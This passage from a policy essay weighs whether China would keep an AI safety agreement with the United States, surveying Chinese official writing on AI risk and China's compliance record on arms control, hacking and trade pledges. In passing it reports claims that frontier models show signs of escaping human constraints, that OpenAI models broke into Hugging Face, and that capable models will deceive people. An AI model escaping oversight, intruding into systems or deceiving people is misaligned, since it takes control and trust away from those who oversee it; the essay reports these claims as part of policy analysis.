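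R Street faults Beijing for sending diplomats, but this is also weak evidence of bad faith, because R Street makes the same complaint about the United States sending Bessent. It says his Treasury Department "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

More recent Chinese writing does give McGuire some support. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* on the challenges of governing AI worldwide, Qing Yuan (2026) blames unilateral export controls for eroding trust between the major powers and making it difficult to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The article recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and everyday services. A sceptic could fairly reply that this list leaves out everything an agreement on frontier models would have to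 cover.

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments agreed in September offer a test of McGuire's account of Chinese motives. If Chinese officials keep attending, bring people who understand the models and report incidents while Washington makes no concessions on chips, his account will look too narrow. If they lose interest as soon as chips are no longer up for negotiation, he will have been right.

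### Beijing is afraid of something else

Other sceptics accept that Beijing is worried about AI but think its worries are different. Kevin Allison, writing in Lewis and colleagues, expects a working group or a hotline at best, because the two sides define risk differently and Beijing cares most about protecting the Party. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve Party control.

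There is good evidence that Beijing sees AI as a threat to political and social stability. On 13 September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six main risks from AI, one of which, Rao noted, was a threat to the security of the political regime. In the Straits Times article *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke wrote that Beijing has a more immediate fear than rogue AI agents: that people will use the technology to tear society apart.

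If "safety" in Beijing mostly means political stability, China might sign an agreement on safe AI, censor its chatbots more strictly and consider the promise kept. But an AI system that escaped its operators would also be outside the Party's control, and terrorists with an AI-designed disease would kill Chinese people as readily as Americans. McGuire himself says both countries have an interest in preventing this kind of terrorism. Qing Yuan describes criminals using AI in 2026 to attack water and power systems in several cities around the world.

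These shared dangers give Beijing much more reason to keep some commitments than others. Fear of terrorists gives it a reason to keep dangerous models away from the public, but not to stop building them in a guarded state laboratory. Chinese leaders would see a secret training run as reckless only if they thought they might lose control of their own model. Whether they think so is probably the most important thing to find out about their fears, and also the hardest.

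Emily Otto, another contributor to Lewis and colleagues, thinks loss of control is the common ground. She argues that either country would frantically try to stop a self-improving AI that had gone catastrophically wrong. She may be right, but by then it could be too late, and a government's panic after a disaster does not show that it would give up an advantage beforehand.

### What Chinese officials have written about human survival

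The best evidence that the Party takes loss of control seriously is one sentence in Qing Yuan's *Qiushi* article of 16 November 2026. In it, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, and that AI might then develop goals that differ from human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" (runaway recursive self-improvement), which might even threaten human survival.

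Readers disagree about how much the sentence means. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean only that AI is advancing very quickly. The rest of the sentence is hard to play down, though, because it explicitly mentions human survival.

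Editors at Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, are unlikely to have printed a warning about human extinction by accident. On 27 November, the journal's website repeated the warning word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter piece that referred readers to the original. The editors evidently still stood by the warning after eleven days, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since it is the same text from the same publisher.

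However, the *Qiushi* article gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan and does not attribute the sentence to Xi. In the passages of Xi's July speech that Chen Zhimin (2026) quotes in *中国引领人工智能全球治理的三重路径*, Xi repeats his usual line about human control and does not mention extinction. The *Qiushi* article uses the same line when discussing what governments should do, and despite its alarm about survival, it does not propose a pause or a cap.

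The tone, at least, has hardened since the summer. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) asked on *Qiushi*'s website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, who should take the blame if AI ran out of control. Zhong quoted two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people regard the risk as real, and blamed American policy for paying too little attention to safety. By November Qing Yuan was stating the danger directly, without relying on foreign scientists.

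Scher's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have collected older statements of this kind. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes these:

- In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button.
- In July 2024 an official report from a meeting of the Party's Central Committee listed AI risks beside biohazards and natural disasters and called, for the first time, for monitoring AI safety.
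- In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.
- In June 2025 Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist and one of CnAISDA's leaders, warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

The collection is useful but deliberately one-sided, because MIRI favours an international agreement and set out to gather encouraging remarks. It does not compare those remarks with anything China has done. Yao and the other scientists quoted cannot commit the government. The officials risked as little by making their remarks as Xi did by endorsing human control, so their remarks are equally weak evidence that China would comply.

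The 2024 Central Committee report and the *Qiushi* article deserve somewhat more weight because Party officials read them for guidance. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have less reason to alarm its own cadres. Both documents are some evidence of what the leadership believes, though they cannot show that it would give up capability because of those beliefs.

### Arms control as a form of struggle

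McGuire's last argument is that Chinese leaders would see any limit on AI as arms control and would therefore approach it with suspicion. He reports that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

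He adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, so its leaders have no such memory to draw on. Talks between Washington and Moscow had produced nothing of substance before the crisis, he writes, but within nine months of it the two had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

The doctrine better explains why China would refuse to sign a treaty than why it would cheat on one. A strategist who thinks concessions ruined the Soviet Union would advise Xi to stay out of a treaty, which fits China's habit of declining detailed agreements. The same strategist might be content with a treaty that held back the stronger side. The PLA is also not alone in believing that great powers use arms control to protect their advantages, since Dodge and Hochberg believe much the same about China.

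McGuire's account of what Beijing wants contradicts Dodge and Hochberg's. Dodge and Hochberg say Beijing strongly favours AI arms control because China would be the side that benefits. McGuire says it has long refused substantive arms control and would resist any limit on its ability to catch up. China's response to the calls for a slowdown in September fits McGuire's account better.

The Hugging Face break-in could have been a small version of the shock that McGuire thinks China lacks. Zhong mostly blamed the Americans. But two months later the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. A communication line was also among the first things Washington and Moscow agreed on after the Cuban missile crisis.

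### The sceptics want different things

Dodge and Hochberg want no agreement. They would deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and have the United States advance as fast as it can. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs will weaken by half in five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last the full ten. They note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the paper containing this passage.

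R Street favours talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but warns both governments not to let them turn into enforceable limits. Its objection to such limits would apply to any rival whose compliance was hard to check, so better inspection should weaken it regardless of who governs China.

McGuire wants an agreement eventually. He would restrict talks to safety, keep export controls off the agenda and tighten those controls until the American lead grew from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply because superior American models could detect cheating and make reprisals possible. He therefore expects China to break an agreement under present conditions, whereas Dodge and Hochberg expect it to do so for as long as the Party rules.

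He does not explain why the United States would offer to limit itself once it was two years ahead and had less reason to do so. If the lead is now closer to three months than eight, Washington would also need time to reverse the trend before it could begin the negotiation he has in mind. Wagman's proposed warning signs would not require a wider American lead.

### Which premises the record can test

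Some of the sceptics' premises concern how China behaves, and its past conduct can support or weaken them. Others concern intentions or a situation that has never arisen.

| Premise | What would test it |
|---|---|
| China breaks limits it has accepted when breaking them pays | Its conduct under arms, cyber, trade and environmental agreements that cost it something |
| The Party lets Chinese companies ignore rules it has signed | Whether regulators have enforced costly rules against large, favoured firms |
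| Beijing uses safety talks to get chips | Whether it keeps taking part when chips are not on offer |
| "Safety" in China means protecting Party rule | Whether regulators make developers test for loss of control as well as for forbidden political content |
| PLA doctrine makes China an unreliable partner | Whether it has broken the arms agreements it signed, or mainly refused to sign |
| A smaller gap between models makes cheating more likely | Very little so far, because no country has signed a limit on frontier AI |
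| Beijing already intends to cheat | Almost nothing before an agreement exists, short of leaked plans |

Dodge and Hochberg rely most heavily on the last of these. They support it with history, mainly China's conduct under trade agreements and the Soviet Union's under arms treaties, and quote no Chinese document or official. The Soviet record is weak evidence about Beijing, which has signed arms control agreements of its own.

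## How has China kept its arms control commitments?

China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it. It also made several promises to the United States about missile exports. Some of these commitments forbade sales or experiments that China had good reasons to want.

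Most accusations that China has broken its arms control commitments come from the US government. The main source is the State Department's annual report to Congress, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). The April 2025 edition covers conduct in 2024. The department uses "violation" only when it has determined that a country broke a binding treaty, and "concern" when it suspects a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. This edition finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but every public finding about China is a concern.

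Washington usually keeps its evidence secret, and *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, criticised how little the 2020 report offered. Outsiders therefore also have to judge Washington's reliability, and its record is mixed. In 1984 it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 1992 President Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed. In 2002 Washington was sure that Iraq had chemical and biological stockpiles, but it found none after the invasion.

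### Missile sales

In the 1980s and 1990s China sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. The United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The regime is voluntary and has no means of verification. China never joined, but in 1992 it promised the United States in writing that it would follow the regime's guidelines.

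The next year, the United States concluded that China had shipped parts of its M-11 missile to Pakistan, and imposed sanctions. Chinese officials argued that the M-11 fell outside the limits because its advertised range was just under 300 kilometres. But that range assumed a warhead much heavier than 500 kilograms, and the missile would fly further with a lighter one. In 1994 China agreed to judge missiles by what they were inherently capable of, which closed the loophole. In November 2000 it promised not to help any country, in any way, to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. In return, the United States waived sanctions for past sales. China published a list of controlled missile exports in 2002.

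The Chinese government seems to have largely kept the central part of this promise. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites official US reports that Beijing has stopped transferring complete missile systems. But Chinese companies and individuals have continued to sell parts and materials. Between June 2023 and May 2025, the United States announced sanctions on Chinese suppliers to Iran's missile programme at least four times and on suppliers to Pakistan's at least three times. In April 2026, the State Department said entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of missile equipment.

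China usually answers that it enforces its own export laws and does not recognise unilateral US sanctions. American officials have asked it to investigate specific cases, and the 2023 compliance report described most of those raised in 2022 as unresolved. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said in 2017 that China had never put enough effort into stopping the trade, and that after 20 years this had become "a choice".

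That criticism is fair, because a country that promises not to help "in any way" has at least taken on a duty to try to prevent such help. But small brokers who relabel shipments are hard for any government to stop, so the missile trade is better evidence of weak enforcement than of leaders who signed intending to cheat.

### Nuclear exports

China's worst conduct came before it had made any relevant promise. According to a 1983 US intelligence estimate quoted by the Congressional Research Service, China had been exporting nuclear materials without international safeguards since 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency. It also helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. This was dangerous, but it did not violate the NPT because China had not yet joined the treaty.

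When China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, it agreed not to help any country without nuclear weapons "to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Nobody inspects the exports of a nuclear-weapon state. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can sometimes find nuclear exports in the importing country, but Pakistan is outside the treaty and admits inspectors only to some of its sites.

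The clearest test came in 1995, when a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. Chinese officials told Washington that the leadership had not known about the sale, and the Clinton administration found no proof that it had. In May 1996 China pledged not to assist nuclear facilities that lacked safeguards, and it tightened its export rules the following year.

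In return, Washington had offered to bring into force a 1985 agreement on civilian nuclear trade. Congress had blocked it until the president certified that China's behaviour had changed, which Clinton did in January 1998. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros, a China scholar who later worked in the Obama White House, found that China's policy and conduct both improved substantially between 1980 and 2004, and that American diplomacy played a large and lasting part. His account is evidence against the idea that the Party cannot keep an arms commitment, but it also suggests that China needed a lot of pressure and some reward.

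The improvement has limits. In 2004 China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines bar members from building reactors in a country that does not put all its nuclear sites under safeguards. China has since continued to build reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. The United States accepts the first two, which China had contracted to build before 2004, but says the other three break the guidelines. China has argued that its earlier agreements with Pakistan cover the three later reactors, and that these are under IAEA safeguards.

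Beijing's reading looks strained, but reactors are impossible to hide, so this was not secret cheating. The group also decides by consensus and cannot punish anyone. The United States showed little respect for the rule either when it persuaded the group to exempt India in 2008. A more worrying case came in March 2025, when the US Commerce Department restricted trade with a Chinese company over its "contributions to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear activities", the kind of help China had promised in 1996 to prevent.

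### Civilian sites that inspectors visit

The NPT does not oblige the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. China accepts them voluntarily under an agreement in force since 1989. It gives the IAEA a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses some to inspect. The agency has reported no diversion of material from the selected sites in its annual statements.

The clean result is limited evidence that China keeps its commitments. China decides which sites to list for inspection and has separate military plants, so it would gain very little by diverting material from a reactor where inspectors count the fuel.

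Its reporting on civilian plutonium has been worse. In 1997 China and eight other countries adopted guidelines under which each would publish its holdings every year. China stopped after reporting its holdings for the end of 2016, while it was planning reactors and reprocessing plants that could also produce plutonium for weapons. No inspector checks these figures, and a country that stops sending them faces no penalty.

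### The nuclear testing moratorium

China conducted its last announced nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and declared a moratorium starting the next day. For the thirtieth anniversary, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presented the moratorium as proof of "restraint, reliability, and responsibility". The test ban treaty, which China signed in September 1996, prohibits any nuclear explosion. It is not yet in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so.

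It is less clear how small an explosion counts as a test. Weapons scientists can squeeze plutonium with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) explains that the "zero-yield standard" allows these subcritical experiments and treats any experiment that does start such a reaction as a test. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, writes that all the negotiators understood the ban this way. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, object that the treaty has no agreed definition of a test and that the line is hard to draw in practice.

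American suspicions grew stronger over several years. In 2019 the State Department thought China had "probably" carried out several weapons-related tests or experiments the year before, but did not conclude that it had broken the ban. In April 2025 it still recorded only a concern, citing China's lack of transparency. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had muffled its tests by "decoupling", or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT.

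China called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. The suspicion is understandable, because Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis", and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before making the accusation. The charge could still be true, even if the United States wanted a pretext. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that American experiments with ordinary explosives between 2021 and 2023 may have helped analysts to recognise a muffled test in old data. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the United States carried out a similar experiment in a tunnel in 2026.

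The public evidence is a faint seismic signal. On 6 February, the treaty's monitoring body, the CTBTO (2026), said that its network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more and had detected all six North Korean tests. On 17 February, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, at the time in question. Both were far below the 500-ton level, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause. The coordinates it gave for them are nearly 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals can be badly wrong.

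Other investigators did not get much further:

- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal from the Lop Nur region whose wave pattern could fit an explosion. Liang reports its caution that small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station records them, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.
- Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of test tunnels from March and June 2020 and saw no significant change. China could have used another part of the site, or left nothing visible from above.
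- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of data for weak signals resembling past events in the region. The search produced 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June and 12 on the day before. Twenty fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining and other industry. The alleged test, at 9:18 GMT, falls in the same part of the day.

The signal alone cannot show whether the event was a nuclear test. American officials gave its magnitude as about 2.75. A standard formula for explosions in hard rock puts an unmuffled blast of that size at roughly 5 tons, an amount of ordinary explosive that a mine might use. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which estimated that a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The same signal could therefore come from a muffled nuclear test of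 100 to 200 tons in rock, or almost 400 tons in salt, where the factor can reach 70. Rodgers and Bermudez think the salt lake at Lop Nur suits this method, but Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite and other rock.

China would have something to gain from a secret test, because it has acknowledged only about 45 tests, against 1,054 for the United States, and its designers therefore have less data. According to the National Academies, explosions below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield designs, and larger ones up to 1,000 tons could help improve designs for compact weapons. A secret test is plausible but unproved on the public evidence. No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by mid-February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

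Investigators could learn much more with access to the site. Once in force, the treaty would allow on-site inspections, and the *Machine learning inference* paper describes how gamma rays from debris in the vessel that contained an experiment could reveal its yield. In October 2026, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relayed a CNN report that the two governments had discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories and that China had raised the idea first. The proposal suggests that China is willing to allow some openness, though a laboratory tour would not show what happened in a tunnel six years ago.

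### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Members must declare any stocks and factories they have had, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that could make banned substances. China was one of 14 countries that declared former weapons factories, and the OPCW has confirmed that all of those factories were destroyed or converted. The OPCW carried out its 500th industry inspection in China in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

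The American allegations concern research that these visits do not cover. The United States suspects Chinese military institutes of studying toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents", drugs such as fentanyl that can incapacitate or kill when sprayed. The convention permits research for medicine and protection, so a laboratory's purpose can matter as much as the substances it holds.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to a separate State Department report, China "appears to be violating" the Chemical Weapons Convention. The department's main report that year mentioned only "concerns with China's interest" in such agents. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) listed Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria, but not China, as the countries the department had found in breach. China denies any violation and has often pointed out that the United States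 was late in destroying its own stockpile. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

Any member of the convention can respond to such suspicions by demanding a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another country at short notice, but none has ever done so. Washington may fear revealing its sources or inviting inspectors into its own laboratories. Until a member uses the procedure, the allegation will probably remain unresolved.

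### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans members from developing or keeping germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and requires them to destroy any weapons they already have. It has no inspectors, but members have promised to exchange information every year. China has done so since 1989, a better record than many countries have.

The State Department believes that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and that it turned anthrax, plague, cholera and other agents into weapons. If those dates are right, China plainly breached the Biological Weapons Convention for several years after joining it in 1984. China has always denied having had such a programme, and its annual reports have never mentioned the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the department thinks production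 took place.

But the department's public case is thin. The department dates production at the two sites to before "China" signed the convention in 1972, but the government in Taiwan was the one that signed. It does not describe the evidence that the programme lasted into the late 1980s. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who defected in 1992, wrote that Soviet intelligence had blamed two outbreaks of haemorrhagic fever in western China on an accident at a weapons laboratory. His account is second-hand and nobody has confirmed it.

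The department says that Chinese military medical institutes studied marine toxins and other biotechnology in 2024 and left the toxin work out of their annual reports. It does not call this a weapons programme. It also warns that China could probably use publicly available AI tools for biological weapons work, though the same is true of almost any country with competent biologists.

Inspectors could have answered at least some of these questions, because production plants are harder to justify as peaceful than research is. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets. China is therefore not to blame for the lack of inspections, regardless of what its laboratories are doing.

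### Agreements that China refused to join

Much of the frustration with China concerns agreements it never made. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, by NTI's count, but it had never accepted a limit on them, so it broke none by building more. New START, the last treaty limiting the largest arsenals, bound only the United States and Russia and lapsed in February 2026. AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported that China publicly rejects talks on a three-way treaty with them. It usually argues that the United States and Russia should cut their far bigger arsenals first.

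The commitment China has come closest to breaching is Article VI of the NPT, under which every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. China's large nuclear build-up, combined with its refusal to talk, is difficult to reconcile with that. But the other nuclear powers are also modernising their arsenals, and the article sets no deadline or numerical target by which to judge any of them.

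An open refusal at least lets the United States plan accordingly, while a broken promise could leave it holding back alone, and the same is true of a pause on AI. PLA strategists see arms control as a struggle, which helps explain China's refusals, but the record contains much less evidence of broken promises than of refusals.

China can also withdraw from talks without breaking a commitment. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control consultations with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The consultations had begun only the previous November. Four months after the suspension, Xi still joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. Trump raised "denuclearization" with Xi in May 2026 but got no commitment, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). A dispute over Taiwan could just as easily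 interrupt an AI dialogue, so an agreement that depended on regular talks to settle suspicions would be fragile.

### Did checking make a difference?

| Case | Obligation | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile exports | Promises of 1992, 1994 and 2000 not to spread missiles that can carry nuclear weapons | None, apart from foreign intelligence | State sales of complete missiles stopped; companies still sell parts |
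| Nuclear exports | NPT from 1992; pledge on unsafeguarded sites in 1996; supplier guidelines from 2004 | No inspection of exporters; some inspection of importers | Large improvement; open dispute over reactors in Pakistan |
| Civilian nuclear sites | Voluntary safeguards from 1989 | IAEA inspections at selected sites | No reported diversion |
| Nuclear testing | Moratorium and signed test ban, both from 1996 | Seismic network, reliable above about 500 tons; no site inspections yet | No known test above that level; unproved US accusation below it |
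| Chemical weapons | Ban, declarations and destruction from 1997 | Routine inspections; challenge inspections never used | No breach shown at declared sites; US concern about military research |
| Biological weapons | Ban and destruction from 1984 | None; annual reports only | Possible breach in the 1980s; continuing US concern |
| Limits on warheads | None accepted | None | Refusal, so no breach |

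China's record looks better where outsiders could check it. Nobody has publicly shown a breach at a site that inspectors visited, or a Chinese nuclear explosion since 1996 large enough for the seismic network to identify. The open accusations concern very small explosions, laboratories without inspectors and companies that sell parts abroad.

This pattern is consistent with a government that complied only when watched, but also with one that mostly complied everywhere, because suspicions about an innocent country can remain unresolved without good inspections to clear it. If China had destroyed its last biological weapon on the day it joined the convention, the State Department might well be just as unable to confirm it today.

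Six cases are also very few. Three had inspectors or sensors and three did not, and even if checking had no effect, the three cleanest records would all fall in the first group by luck one time in 20. The temptation to cheat also differs between the groups, since China had little use for fuel from an inspected power station but could earn money and influence by selling missiles.

China cut back its nuclear and missile sales in the 1990s even though no inspector ever visited its exporters, which suggests that formal inspections are not always needed to change its behavior. American intelligence detected enough of the sales for Washington to complain, and Washington could offer nuclear trade or impose sanctions depending on how China responded. Beijing stopped the large, visible sales by its own state companies but did much less about the small ones.

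## How has China kept its cyber, trade and environmental agreements?

China's record on its hacking, trade and pollution promises may be a better guide to whether it would keep an AI limit than its record on arms control. Most of those promises required Beijing to give up something of commercial value, or to make Chinese firms give it up. An AI limit would also have to bind companies that profit from the technology, while arms control mostly restricts armies, weapons laboratories and a few exporters.

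### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers, many of them soldiers, stole designs and business plans for the benefit of Chinese competitors. On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced an understanding. Obama said that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage, according to the White House's official transcript, *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi, speaking through an interpreter, left out the words about commercial advantage, but the written version included them. It covered theft "with the intent to provide a competitive advantage to companies or commercial sectors", according to Jones Day's *U.S. and China Agree to Collaborate in Addressing Cyber Theft Scourge* (2015).

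The ban was narrow and let both governments keep hacking each other's ministries and armed forces. Earlier in 2015, hackers whom American officials linked to China had taken the records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, and the pledge would have allowed that. It would also allow China to break into American phone networks to listen to officials. Elly Rostoum, writing in Lewis and colleagues, describes it as a deal "to stop hacking each other", but anyone who reads it that broadly will mistake a lot of permitted spying for violations.

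The pledge required little of Washington, because Obama maintained that the United States did not steal secrets for commercial gain. Neither side accepted inspectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* explains that they agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious hacking, and to meet twice a year to review the speed and quality of their responses.

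The best public count of what happened next came from FireEye, an American company that investigated break-ins for its customers. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and found 262 successful break-ins since early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives more than 70 break-ins in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. These monthly figures must include break-ins continuing from earlier months, because 70 new ones a month would have reached 262 in less than four months. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be keeping its word.

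But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye noticed a further dip just before Xi's visit, which Beijing may have arranged to avoid embarrassment. The pledge therefore can't explain most of the fall, and there are several other candidates:

- Xi was reorganising the military and bringing its hackers under central control. He was also cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which probably stopped some soldiers from stealing secrets on the side.
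- The hackers may have become better at hiding. FireEye could see only what its customers and sensors showed it, and one group switched to tools that were harder to detect after a report exposed its old ones.
- The United States had begun to punish the hacking. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged foreign officials with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions, and a week before Xi arrived he said that measures against China were in preparation.

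Better concealment probably explains only part of the fall in detected attacks, since FireEye found no coordinated change in the groups' methods. The timing of the fall best matches the American charges, although the military reforms were under way in the same months. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials took the decline as proof that their approach had worked. If they were right, Xi was already reducing the attacks when he made his promise, and he made it partly to avoid sanctions.

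The hacking also continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company, apparently to steal them. Navigation software can guide a missile or a tractor, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify such thefts without knowing who would use the data, so it could not tell whether they broke the pledge.

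American officials later decided that China had broken its 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. In November 2017, prosecutors charged three men from Boyusec, a security firm in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble, partly after the pledge was made. Officials said they had asked Beijing for help with the case and received no meaningful response. A year later, the US Trade Representative wrote that China "shows no sign of ceasing" its support for commercial hacking and singled out a group called APT10, MeriTalk reported. In December 2018, the Justice Department charged two members of APT10. It said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security and that the hacking violated the 2015 pledge. Britain also accused China of breaking its commitments, and Beijing denied all the accusations.

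The Trade Representative's finding of a violation is probably right, although the office had a motive to find one because it was building a case for tariffs. The prosecutors named people, victims and dates, and the hacking seems to have moved from army units to the security ministry and its contractors, who were harder to catch. Beijing kept the pledge for about two years at most. Once Washington had imposed tariffs in 2018, partly over this hacking, China could no longer avoid them by holding back.

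### The Phase One purchases

In January 2020, China and the United States signed the Phase One trade agreement. China promised to buy $200 billion in American goods and services over two years, beyond matching its 2017 purchases each year. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, compared the targets with the trade figures. The Cattle Range's *China bought none of the $200 billion it promised from the U.S* (2022) gives the targets he used: at least $227.9 billion in 2020 and $274.5 billion in 2021, or $502.4 billion in all.

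China bought $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of what it had committed to buy. Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have totaled $302.4 billion, so China bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised and fell almost $14 billion short of the 2017 pace.

The pandemic explains part of this. Chinese tourists and students count as buyers of American services, and most of them stopped travelling within weeks of the signing. Boeing also could not deliver its 737 MAX to Chinese airlines because regulators had grounded it. Oil prices collapsed in the spring of 2020, so each tanker of American crude counted for less toward a target set in dollars. The agreement provided for talks if an unforeseeable event caused delays, and both governments acknowledged in it that market conditions might affect the timing of purchases within a year.

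Tariffs also hindered China's purchases. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s trade deal with China* (2022) points out that most of the American tariffs stayed in place throughout, as did China's retaliatory ones. FreightWaves' *Grading Trump’s China trade deal* cites Bown's estimate that American exports to China would have been 19 percent higher with no trade war and no deal. His analysis, republished in WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, calls the target unrealistic from the start. The extra purchases due in 2021 were over 60 percent larger than those due in 2020, so China had almost no chance of catching up if it fell behind in the first year.

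These excuses explain some shortfalls better than others. China bought 83 percent of the agricultural goods it had committed to buy, according to Mullen in *US-China trade deal a 'historic failure'*. It needed the feed because its farmers were rebuilding pig herds after a swine fever epidemic. Energy purchases reached only about 37 percent of the commitment by Bown's count, although China imported a record volume of crude oil in 2020. Its largest oil companies belong to the state, so Beijing could surely have ordered them to buy more American oil. It seems to have bought only what it wanted.

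China did better on promises that required only a change in its own rules. For example, it lifted its limits on foreign ownership of securities firms by the agreed date, though it had already planned to do so later that year.

The deal let Washington respond to a breach with tariffs, but Washington had already imposed most of the tariffs it might have threatened. The Biden administration complained but did not use the deal's penalties, and Washington did not open a formal investigation until October 2025.

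Jianli Yang (2025), in *On China Trade Issues, Trust Needs Verification*, cites Phase One as part of a pattern of "partial compliance, selective interpretation, and strategic delay". Yang, a Chinese dissident based in the United States, complains that China's pledges in the 2025 trade truce are vague and hard to monitor. The Phase One purchase commitments were specific, and anyone could look up the shortfall every month, but China still did not meet them.

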